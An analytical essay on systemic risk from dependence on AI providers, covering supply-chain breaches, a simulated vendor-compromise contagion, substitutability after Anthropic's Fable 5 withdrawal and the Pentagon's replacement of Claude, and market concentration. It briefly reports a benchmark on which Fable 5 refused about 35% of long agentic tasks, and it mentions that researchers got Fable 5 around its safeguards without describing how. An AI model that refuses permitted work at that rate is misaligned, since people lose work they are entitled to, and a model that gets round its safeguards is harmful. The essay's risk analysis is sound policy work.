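In November 2025 criminals used a fraudulent text message to break into Mixpanel, an analytics company, and obtained profile data on some of the businesses and programmers who use OpenAI's models (Jungco, 2025, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*). OpenAI's own systems were unaffected, but the stolen data could help someone write a convincing fake message from OpenAI.

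The breach of May 2026 came closer to the update channel. Attackers had tampered with TanStack, a free software library that many companies build into their products, and two OpenAI employees' devices picked up the malicious code. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited set of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but it decided to replace the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine and told users to update by 12 June, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). If an attacker had been able to sign software with those certificates, users' computers could have accepted a fake application as OpenAI's.

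An attack in March 2026 compromised LiteLLM, a free tool that lets a company's software send requests to many different models, and affected thousands of firms (OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026)). Firms use such tools partly to switch easily between providers. The attack bypassed the model developers, so a regulator that had mapped only firms' links to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have missed their dependence on LiteLLM.

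The best evidence on silent failure is an accident at Anthropic, where three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse from August to early September 2025. Anthropic later published an unusually detailed explanation (Willison, 2025). One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server. It affected under 1% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic. The peak was 0.18% for customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud.

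So a large developer with strong reasons to look took weeks to find a fault that nobody was trying to hide. The bug's reach also depended heavily on how users accessed the model. A count of everyone who used Sonnet 4 would have overstated that reach, because most of the problems occurred on Anthropic's own servers.

### A simulated compromise

Since no serious compromise has happened, researchers have tried to simulate one. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, built an artificial financial system of 220 banks and 60 AI vendors. Each bank uses about 11 vendors on average, and the most popular vendor serves 194 banks. The banks also have 1,400 loans and similar exposures to one another. Leytes, who works for a company that sells anti-fraud software to banks, starts each run by compromising one vendor and then follows the system day by day for about a month:

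- each compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting every other vendor that shares a customer with it, and an 18% chance of recovering
- each compromised vendor may impair the banks it serves, adding 10 to 35 points each time on a scale of 100
- a bank with 40 points or more passes losses to the banks exposed to it
- a bank fails when those losses use up about 94% of its capital.

These are the averages from 150 runs:

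| Vendor compromised first | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that fail | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middling | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Among the least critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 |

The top vendors were about three times as critical as the middling vendors on Leytes's scale but caused about eight times the loss, because their customers included more of the largest banks. When Leytes simulated compromising ten minor vendors at once, only about 27 banks were impaired and the loss was close to zero. If vendors took twice as long to repair themselves, the loss from a top vendor rose to $2,342 billion.

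The simulation's weak point is its first rule, which lets a compromise spread between vendors that share a customer. A typical vendor shares a customer with 41 others, so a compromise spreads to about four more vendors on the first day, and each stays infectious for five or six days. That makes the simulated attack more contagious than measles. At the peak, a typical bank would have about eight of its eleven vendors compromised at once. In reality, an attacker inside an AI developer doesn't get into a credit-scoring company merely because one bank buys from both. Leytes acknowledges that real spread would need shared code or login systems, and many of the losses probably depend on the first rule.

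The simulation also treats an outage, a corrupted model and data theft the same way once they reach a bank, and it doesn't let banks switch to another vendor. It therefore can't show which kind of failure is worst or how much a fallback would help.

Leytes also trained software to pick out the dangerous vendors in advance, using outcomes generated with a formula based on incident severity, vendor criticality and repair time. The software scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.74 for a simple ranking by exposure to the biggest banks. Because the software was largely recovering the formula, the gap between the scores is weak evidence about real vendors.

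### When a shared provider becomes the target

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve and stress that the views are their own, ask how an attacker would choose between a shared provider and a single firm. Breaking into the provider harms everyone who depends on it, but it costs more and carries a greater risk of punishment. The value of each attack to the attacker is:

Shared provider = λ × M × K − c − P

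Single firm = λ × v − d

Here K is the number of dependents, M is the harm to each, and λ is how much the attacker gains from harm. Attacking the provider costs c, plus an expected punishment P. Attacking a single firm does harm v and costs d. The provider becomes the better target once K exceeds:

K* = (c + P − d + λv) ÷ (λM)

Suppose M is 1, v is 3, c is 10 and d is 1. A criminal who wants money might have a λ of 1 and fear a punishment worth 20, which gives a threshold of 32 dependents. A saboteur who cares much more about damage, with a λ of 5 and no fear of punishment, has a threshold of 4.8. Nagaraj and Lee use different illustrative numbers and get 35.8 for the criminal and 4.7 for the saboteur.

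Both figures are illustrations rather than estimates. Nobody knows what λ is for a foreign intelligence service, and a different choice could put the threshold at 5 or 5,000. The model does show the direction of each factor's effect. Stronger security at the provider raises the threshold, and so does a better chance of catching the attacker.

That conclusion assumes that an attack costs the same no matter how many dependents the provider has. But a provider with more customers has more money for security. If every new dependent raised the cost of a break-in by as much as it raised the attacker's gain, the provider would never become the better target. The paper doesn't test whether security spending keeps up with the attacker's gain, and cheap AI hacking tools may be lowering the cost of a break-in.

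Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker choose how hard to try. In one of their examples, the chance of a successful attack is the number of dependents divided by 2,000, so it is 1% with 20 dependents and 5% with 100. The damage is five times as large with 100 dependents, so the expected damage is 25 times as large. If this is roughly right, a bank-style score that rises in proportion to the number of dependents understates the danger from the biggest providers. The extra danger, however, comes from the chance of an attack, which the Basel method deliberately leaves out.

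Their argument also makes the incident record less reassuring. Most attackers want money and go after easy targets, so most recorded attacks are small. Rare saboteurs cause the worst attacks, and years of records of ordinary crime provide very little evidence of what a saboteur would do.

### Indicators, and some hard cases

A regulator could collect the following figures. The example is Larkfield, assuming that each bank uses it for one critical function.

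| Indicator | Larkfield | Useful for an outage? | Useful for a compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical functions that need the provider's live service | 200 | Yes | Partly |
| Functions that receive its updates and could do serious harm if the output were wrong | 750 | No | Yes |
| Depth of access | Clears some payments unaided | A little | Yes |
| Time for an update to reach all users | One week | No | Yes |
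| Time before users notice wrong output | 30 days | No | Yes |
| Money that others would lose if it became insolvent | Not given | No | No |

A simple count of critical functions gives a clearing house and a village bank the same weight. Weighting each function by the number of people it serves or payments it handles would help within one sector, but there is no obvious way to compare card payments with hospital beds. It would be safer to calculate a share for each sector without combining them, much as the EU counts suppliers' customers by category.

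Counting only direct links can seriously understate how far an outage or compromise would spread. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a network of 200 firms in which trouble spreads along every path and weakens with each step. A firm's average effect on others was 0.72 when they counted only its immediate neighbours and 2.47 when they counted the full network, so the direct count captured less than a third of the effect. Their numbers are invented, but Larkfield's 400 cloud customers raise the same problem. Those customers belong in the count for updates but not in the count for live service, so a single total isn't enough.

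A regulator could grade an AI model by its depth of access. Models that see only the text someone pastes in would score lowest, those that read live data would score higher, and those that can change other systems would score highest. CrowdStrike's software would have been at the top of this scale. Fenwick's hypothetical model, which summarises alarms for control rooms, would score low because it can't operate switches. But staff may fail to respond to an urgent alarm if the summary omits it, so the grade should also reflect whether anyone checks the output against another source before relying on it. Coding assistants are even harder to grade because they may have no access to a power grid, yet the code they write can end up in its control software months later.

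**Speed of updates.** The danger is greatest when a new version reaches everyone before any user has tested it. A developer of open-weight models would score as low risk because operators choose when to download new versions, but a tampered file could still reach most of them eventually. A provider could also improve its score by delaying urgent security repairs, which would leave its users worse off. Regulators would therefore have to measure routine updates and emergency repairs separately.

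An operator could estimate how quickly its staff would notice a compromised model by inserting known wrong answers into its own system and timing how long they take to object. The test would underestimate the delay in a real attack, because a competent attacker would make the model fail only in cases that nobody had thought to test.

Money at risk is a useful indicator only for assessing insolvency. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and lender, so adding up all its exposures to Anthropic could count the same dollars twice if Anthropic spends Amazon's money on Amazon's computing services.

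Hours of downtime are much easier to collect than any of these, but they would be the wrong measure because they track how often a provider fails rather than how much damage a failure does. They don't track frequency well either. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) logged an incident of 115 hours, but it began as a fault that mainly stopped new customers from signing up through Apple on an iPhone. Counts of complaints have a similar flaw. Users filed 314,996 outage reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026, after almost none in early 2025, and ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* links the rise partly to growing use. *Claude's Global Outage* (Feng) reports that on 2 March 2026 Claude's website and login failed while the service that other companies' software uses largely kept working. A bank connected to the model through its own software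 might not have noticed a failure that would have drawn many complaints from the public.

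## Substitutability: how quickly users could replace a provider

During the three-day outage at Larkfield, the invented developer, a bank that found another way to screen payments by Monday lunchtime would have lost very little. A bank that needed a fortnight would have gained nothing, because Larkfield would have been running again long before then. Replacing a provider only helps if it happens before a deadline, so a regulator could measure substitutability as a share:

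Substitutability = critical functions that users could restore elsewhere in time ÷ all critical functions that depend on the provider

"In time" means before the interruption lasts longer than the operator can tolerate. British financial firms already set such a limit for their important services. "Elsewhere" can mean another provider or the operator's own fallback, such as staff who do the work by hand.

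Suppose the 200 critical functions that need Larkfield's live service look like this:

| Longest tolerable interruption | Functions | Could be running elsewhere in time |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 80 | 8 |
| One day | 70 | 28 |
| One week | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 76 |

Larkfield's substitutability is 76 ÷ 200, or 38%. If a bank cut its switching time from six weeks to three, the figure would not change, because none of these functions can wait three weeks. The measure also does not distinguish between a function that comes back an hour late and one that never comes back, so a regulator would want to know how many functions are running again after two hours, a day and a week.

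The Basel Committee's substitutability category uses a bank's share of custody, payments, underwriting and trading, which shows how much business would have to move but not how quickly it could. Two AI providers that each had 40% of the market would get the same score, even if one's customers could leave in an hour and the other's would need six months. The European Commission's test, which Larkfield failed, requires supervisors to consider whether customers could move, but it sets no deadline, so an alternative supplier with the "required capacity" counts even if the move would take a year.

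Shelby sorts AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on a manual process or a fixed set of rules within its impact tolerance. It is *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback. Shelby leaves a numerical score to future work.

Whether another company's copy of a model can replace the original depends on the type of failure. A copy of Larkfield's model at a cloud company would be a good substitute if Larkfield's servers burned down, but if an attacker had corrupted the model, the copy would probably be corrupt too.

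### What switching takes

A programmer can often change the model a program uses by editing a line or two of its settings. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old model will probably take much longer. Several other steps also take longer than the swap.

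An operator can switch to a weaker model if it is good enough for the task. At one bank, Larkfield's model clears 10,000 flagged payments a day, and staff can check 2,500 a day. A rival model that clears only 7,500 and passes the rest to staff would keep payments moving. One that clears 7,000 would leave a backlog that grows by 500 payments a day. The bank can learn whether a rival model is good enough only by testing it on the bank's own payments.

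The operator then has to adapt its prompts, the written instructions that its software sends with each request. *PromptBridge* (2025) reports that a prompt tuned for one model often performs substantially worse on a second model than a prompt tuned for the second model. The paper also presents a method for converting prompts automatically, which recovered some of the loss. If the model uses tools, such as a program that looks up an account or releases a payment, the operator also has to check that the new model calls each one correctly.

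Security staff must approve the new model, and in a regulated industry a supervisor may need to hear about it. The operator also needs a contract that covers confidential data. Most of this work can be done in advance, as these invented timings for one bank show:

| Step | Starting from nothing | With a standby model ready |
|---|---|---|
| Find a model that is good enough | 3 days | Done |
| Adapt and retest prompts and tools | 2 weeks | 1 hour for a final check |
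| Security and regulatory approval | 6 weeks | Done |
| Contract | 4 weeks, alongside approval | Done |
| Computing capacity | Depends on rivals | Depends on rivals |

The unprepared bank needs more than eight weeks to switch providers, and the prepared one needs about an hour. To keep its standby ready, the prepared bank has to repeat its tests whenever either model changes. Preparation doesn't resolve the issue in the last row of the table unless the bank also pays a rival to reserve capacity for it.

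### Rivals' spare capacity

Suppose users send AI providers 100 units of work in total, and a provider that handles 40 of them fails. Its rivals handle the other 60, which takes 80% of their computing capacity. Their full capacity is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 units, so they can absorb 15 of the failed provider's 40 units, and the other 25 go unprocessed.

| Rivals' utilisation | Rivals' full capacity | Spare units | Share of the failed provider's work absorbed |
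|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 70% | 86 | 26 | 64% |
| 80% | 75 | 15 | 38% |
| 90% | 67 | 7 | 17% |

Rivals can absorb all of a failed provider's demand only if their utilisation before the failure is no higher than 100% minus that provider's market share. At 80% utilisation, they could fully replace a provider with a fifth of the market but not one with two-fifths. Market share, the Basel proxy, is therefore useful for assessing this step of switching but not the others.

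Fifteen spare units are enough for any one bank, so each bank could truthfully report that it can switch, even though most could not if they all tried to switch on the same day.

Critical functions might still fit within the spare capacity. If they make up a tenth of the failed provider's work, they need only 4 of the 15 spare units. But a rival can't easily tell a hospital's request from a student's, and it will probably serve whoever has a contract or pays most. Users could also stretch the spare capacity by switching to smaller models, which need less computing power per request.

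How quickly users could replace a provider also depends on how it fails. After an insolvency or a government order, the provider's chips still work, and whoever owns them could load a different model. A fire in a data centre destroys the chips as well.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the country, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Redeploying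 Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US export controls take effect, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards. It lifted them in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026)). Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

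Some users had little disruption. When Fable 5 became unavailable, the small firm StudioMeyer (2026) switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and continued working the same evening. Its notes and record of code changes were stored outside the model, so Opus 4.8 could use them.

European executives were more worried by the precedent. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the US could cut off access, and that no alternative was ready. Birchall (2026) reports this unease in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* but gives no example of a company whose operations stopped.

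The episode was an easy test of substitutability, because users could switch to another model from the same company under the same contract, and few could have built anything critical on Fable 5 in three days, although it had caught on quickly. On a service run by the software company Vercel, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in those first days (Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026)). An order against all of Anthropic's models a year after release would have been a much harder test.

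The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that buying the same model from two sellers does not protect a customer from losing it. Anthropic also had to restore Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer with accounts at all three would have lost access everywhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that such controls can reach internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model without anyone logging in. An operator might not discover that it depended on the model until one of those tools stopped.

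A rival American developer might not be an independent fallback, because it is subject to the same government. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before release, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

### The Pentagon's seven months

The US Defense Department provides a fuller test, because it set out to remove all of one provider's models. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk (Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*). This label excludes a supplier, so it is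 nearly the opposite of the designation used for banks and cloud companies.

Replacing Anthropic was hard partly because it had few competitors on classified networks. Until shortly before the dispute, it supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Fortune (2026) described Claude as already widely embedded in military and national security platforms.

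Early estimates of the time needed to replace Claude at the Pentagon varied widely. A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems for a new model could take months, and some military users were delaying the switch or preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end (Reuters, carried by Air Force Times, 2026). Other Pentagon users thought a full replacement could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026).

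In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, after the six-month transition period had ended, officials expected to move the last classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*), which removed one reason for users to delay switching providers.

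People still disagree about how good the Pentagon's replacement for Claude is. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies software to the military, so it has an interest in reassuring its customer. Two weeks later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, but the reports it cites of a struggle to remove Claude date from March.

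Claude kept working throughout the seven months and many users saw no hurry, so a determined organisation would need less time in an emergency. Most operators would find the switch harder, however, because they have smaller budgets and can't get rival developers to compete for the job. Even three weeks, about a tenth of the seven months, would be far too long for a hospital or a payments system.

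### Are AI models easy to swap?

Many people in the industry would expect a provider's failure to matter less than these cases suggest. They argue that models have similar interfaces, that gateways let software switch between them automatically, and that anyone can download a capable model as a last resort. If so, customers could treat models as largely interchangeable.

Providers' interfaces are largely similar. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* notes that DeepSeek's models are easy to switch to because they accept requests, including those that involve tools, in the format OpenAI's customers already use. But a shared format guarantees only that the new model can read the request. One contractor working with the Pentagon complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, which a shared format would not fix.

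A gateway is a service that sits between an operator's software and many models, so the operator can change models without rewriting its software. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that passed through one gateway, OpenRouter. They found that certain early users of a model stayed with it far longer than later arrivals, even though leaving was easy. These users may have stayed because they were satisfied rather than because switching was hard, but the finding suggests that users don't regard models as interchangeable once they have found one that suits their work.

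Vercel's figures are mixed too. After the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June 2026, the model's daily traffic on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. The number of customers grew much faster than the traffic, which suggests that many were trying the model out rather than moving their main work to it.

Gateways also help only users who control the software that sends the requests. A hospital whose records program sends requests to Larkfield cannot redirect them, because the vendor chose the model and wrote the prompts. The gateway itself becomes one more supplier that can fail, as the attack on LiteLLM showed.

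*Downloadable models.* An operator that keeps an open-weight model on its own machines has a fallback that no government or developer can switch off. The quality is often sufficient. An MIT Sloan analysis found that open models averaged 90% of the performance of closed ones and usually closed the gap within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic reroutes “Fable 5” dev requests to a worse model, after backlash*. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could exploit the same security flaw that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to exploit. That test covered a single narrow task, and Anthropic was arguing at the time that the government had overreacted.

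Many businesses also choose models less capable than the best available. Gizmodo cites the financial technology company Ramp's data from 70,000 businesses, in which Fable 5 accounted for 11% of Anthropic's enterprise revenue, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8.

Running a downloaded model is harder than downloading it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so an operator needs at least eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and more to serve many staff at once. An operator that waits for a crisis to rent those chips will be competing with everyone else for the same spare capacity. Smaller models need far less hardware and may be enough for summarising alarms or patient notes.

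Few operators seem to have gone this far. Open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June, but that count covers only four Chinese developers that run their models on their own servers. Customers who use DeepSeek through its own servers could lose access to it just as they could to Claude, although they could run the same model elsewhere. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, and operators of power grids or hospitals may hesitate to approve a Chinese one.

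The petrol comparison therefore works best for a firm that controls its own software, uses an AI model for short, separate tasks and has already tested a second model.

### Agents, customised models and lost skills

Short tasks are easy to move to another provider because each request stands alone. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by choosing its own steps and using other software, is much harder to replace halfway through. If an agent is paying 4,000 supplier invoices and its provider fails after 2,700, the replacement needs a reliable record of which invoices the agent has paid, or it will pay some twice. StudioMeyer recovered quickly because it kept that kind of record outside the model.

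Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 99% per step, that falls to about 37%. A replacement that looks almost as good on single questions can therefore fail far more often on long tasks, unless the operator adds checks during the task.

Tests of Fable 5 provide some evidence on handovers between models. Its safeguards pass certain requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Comparing those scores can't show what an operator would lose by changing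 providers, because one company built both models and the switch between them.

A customised model is harder to replace than an ordinary one. Many developers let customers train a model further on their own examples, but the customised model usually stays on the developer's servers. If the developer fails, the customer has to repeat the training on another model and test it, which is possible only if the customer kept the examples. An operator that customised an open-weight model would still have the finished file. The Pentagon's new suppliers are providing versions of their models tuned for military use, so the department may have to repeat the training and testing the next time it changes provider.

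An operator that loses its AI provider may be able to do the work by hand. Shelby argues that human oversight is a real control only if the operator still has enough staff who can do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional", and the dependency is irreducible however the firm's register classifies it. He gives the example of a firm that replaces its rules-based transaction-monitoring system with an AI model and then scraps the old system. Even a firm with a staffed contact centre behind its customer-service assistant will be tempted to shrink the centre while the assistant works well.

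Staff can lose skills even when they stay in their jobs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, and the tool was a specialised image program rather than a general-purpose model. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

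Substitutability can therefore fall year after year while the operator's contracts and systems stay the same. A bank could measure this by switching the model off for a day and counting how many flagged payments its staff clear. If the bank's plan assumes 2,500 and they clear 500, the backlog will grow by 9,500 payments a day instead of 7,500, and new hires won't help until they are trained.

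## Concentration: market shares, shared suppliers and models that err alike

Concentration is how far the users of a service depend on a few suppliers. It describes a whole market, whereas size and substitutability describe one firm in it. Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same AI model to type up clinic letters but also employs typists who could take over within an hour. That market is completely concentrated, yet losing the provider would hardly matter. Suppose instead that ten developers each supply a tenth of the country's banks, and no bank could leave its developer in under six months. Concentration is low, but any one failure would hurt a tenth of the banks for months.

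Concentration matters because it determines how many operators a single failure affects at once and whether rivals have the capacity to take on a failed provider's customers.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. If four AI providers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

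HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is close to zero when thousands of tiny firms compete and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring gives the big firms most of the weight, so the leader here, with two-fifths of the market, contributes more than half of the 3,000 points. The 2023 US merger guidelines classed a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, but the authorities chose that threshold to catch mergers that might raise prices, and it has no special meaning for outages.

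For outages, it is more useful to divide the number by 10,000. If all operators are the same size and each uses only one provider, the result is the chance that two operators picked at random use the same provider. In this market the chance is 30%.

Now suppose the 40% provider and the 20% provider run on the same cloud, and the other two each have a cloud to themselves. The clouds' shares are 60%, 30% and 10%:

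HHI at the cloud layer = 60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600

The chance that two random operators share a cloud is therefore 46%, even though no operator has changed AI provider. A regulator who looked only at the developers would miss a firm whose failure stops 60% of the market.

An economy-wide index can also hide concentration within a sector. If hospitals, banks, power companies and water companies each made up a quarter of demand, and each sector relied entirely on a different developer, the overall HHI would be 2,500 but the HHI within each sector would be 10,000. A failure at the hospitals' developer would then affect every hospital in the country.

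### The leader depends on what is counted

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is calculated from market shares, which depend on what is counted. Around the end of 2025, four reasonable choices of what to count put three different providers in first place.

| What is counted | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of specialist AI developers | OpenAI, over $20 billion a year | Anthropic, about $9 billion |
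| Businesses' spending on models | Anthropic, 40% | OpenAI, 27% |
| Tokens processed for software developers and businesses | Google, 7 billion a minute | OpenAI, 6 billion |
| Financial firms that use the provider's models | OpenAI, 76% | Google, 57% |

The revenue and token figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI leads on revenue largely because of subscriptions to ChatGPT, which has roughly 800 million weekly users according to Cecchetti and colleagues. Few of those subscriptions are used to run infrastructure such as power grids. Google isn't in the revenue row because it doesn't report sales of its models separately. The spending shares are estimates from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which ranks Anthropic first and is an investor in it.

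The last row comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey that ran from October 2025 to January 2026. The Centre distributed it through partner organisations and LinkedIn, so the sample isn't random. Of the 342 financial firms that answered the question about models, 35% used Anthropic's, which ranked third, and 15% used those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The market has changed a good deal in the year since.

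Firms could name several providers, and on average named more than two and a half, so those percentages aren't market shares. OpenAI's share of all mentions is 29%, and the HHI for the ten most-named providers, calculated from such shares, is about 1,700, which is below the merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market. Yet if OpenAI failed, 76% of the firms would lose a provider they use. That figure is more useful for assessing cascading failure, though it doesn't show what the firms used OpenAI for.

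Token counts are also a poor measure of how important a use is. A bank that screens 10,000 payments a day for fraud, at 500 tokens each, uses 5 million tokens a day. One programmer with a coding agent can easily use as many. A ranking by tokens would therefore give the programmer the same weight as the bank's fraud screening.

The best ranking would count the critical functions that rely on each provider, but nobody has published one. It could look quite different from rankings by revenue, tokens or users. Fenwick, the invented developer whose model summarises alarms in 60 control rooms, would rank very low on those measures but could lead in power and water.

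Even within a sector, the leading provider can depend on which firms are counted. Among the fintechs (financial technology companies) in the Cambridge survey, 57% used Amazon's cloud and 19% used Microsoft's. Among traditional financial institutions, 43% used Microsoft's and 29% used Amazon's. A regulator worried about payments and deposits should presumably give more weight to the traditional institutions, since they hold most of the money.

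### The Bank of England's AI survey

The most detailed official evidence on concentration in any one sector comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth edition of its survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version with detailed questions about AI agents. The previous edition (2024) had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks.

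| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rated high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Third parties' share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warned that changes in respondents and questions limit comparisons between editions. When the survey opened, Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that taking part was voluntary. The cloud figures may not measure exactly the same thing either, since the 2026 figure covers "cloud and compute relationships" and the 2024 figure covers named cloud providers.

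The 53% has had most of the press attention, but it is easy to misread because it is a share of high-materiality systems, which are a shrinking share of all AI systems. High-materiality systems from outside suppliers fell from about 5.6% of all AI systems (35% of 16%) to about 3.7% (53% of 7%). Their number must still have risen, because Wraight reports more high-materiality systems in total than two years earlier, but some of that rise will come from the 78 additional firms in the survey.

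The percentages also describe big firms much better than small ones. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. If those ten firms bought less from outside than the rest, the 39% figure could greatly understate how much a typical small lender depends on third parties.

In 2024 the three most-named model providers had 44% of mentions, up from 18% in 2022, and the three most-named data providers had 33%, up from 25%. The Bank asked each firm to list its top three providers of each kind, which tends to understate dependence. If 100 firms each listed one of three big developers and two small specialists, the big three would get 100 of the 300 mentions, or 33%, although every firm depended on one of them.

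The top-three figure also doesn't show how the three divide their share. The HHI is about 2,100 if the three largest clouds split their 79% equally, but above 6,000 if one of them has nearly all of it. If its largest provider failed, the first market would lose about a quarter of its cloud service, and the second would lose more than three-quarters.

How dangerous this concentration is today depends partly on what firms use AI for. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems. Four-fifths of the firms in the full survey had deployed agents, most often for office productivity and coding. But no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as starting payments or executing trades. So British finance already depends widely on AI providers, though probably not yet heavily in the functions that could bring down a payment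 system. Wraight reports that 40% of firms see reliance on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and that 63% expect it to be one within three years.

### Shared clouds and chips

Shelby argues that the infrastructure under AI models is more concentrated than the models themselves. The 2024 survey is consistent with this, with 73% for the top three cloud providers and 44% for the top three model providers. A group of bankers, technologists and academics that advises the regulators reached a similar view. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, concentration arises "particularly at the model and compute levels, with limited alternatives". The group drew partly on a survey of its members' own contacts, so its view is informed opinion more than measurement.

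Measuring how much developers share a cloud is harder than the example of the 60% cloud suggests, because large developers use several. Suppose the 40% provider now splits its work evenly between cloud X, which also hosts the 20% provider, and cloud Y, which also hosts the 30% provider. The 10% provider still has cloud Z to itself. The clouds' shares are then 40%, 50% and 10%, and the HHI is 4,200.

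What happens when a cloud fails depends on how the 40% provider has arranged its systems:

| Cloud that fails | Market stopped if the 40% provider needs both clouds | Market stopped if it can run on either |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 20% |
| Y | 70% | 30% |
| Z | 10% | 10% |

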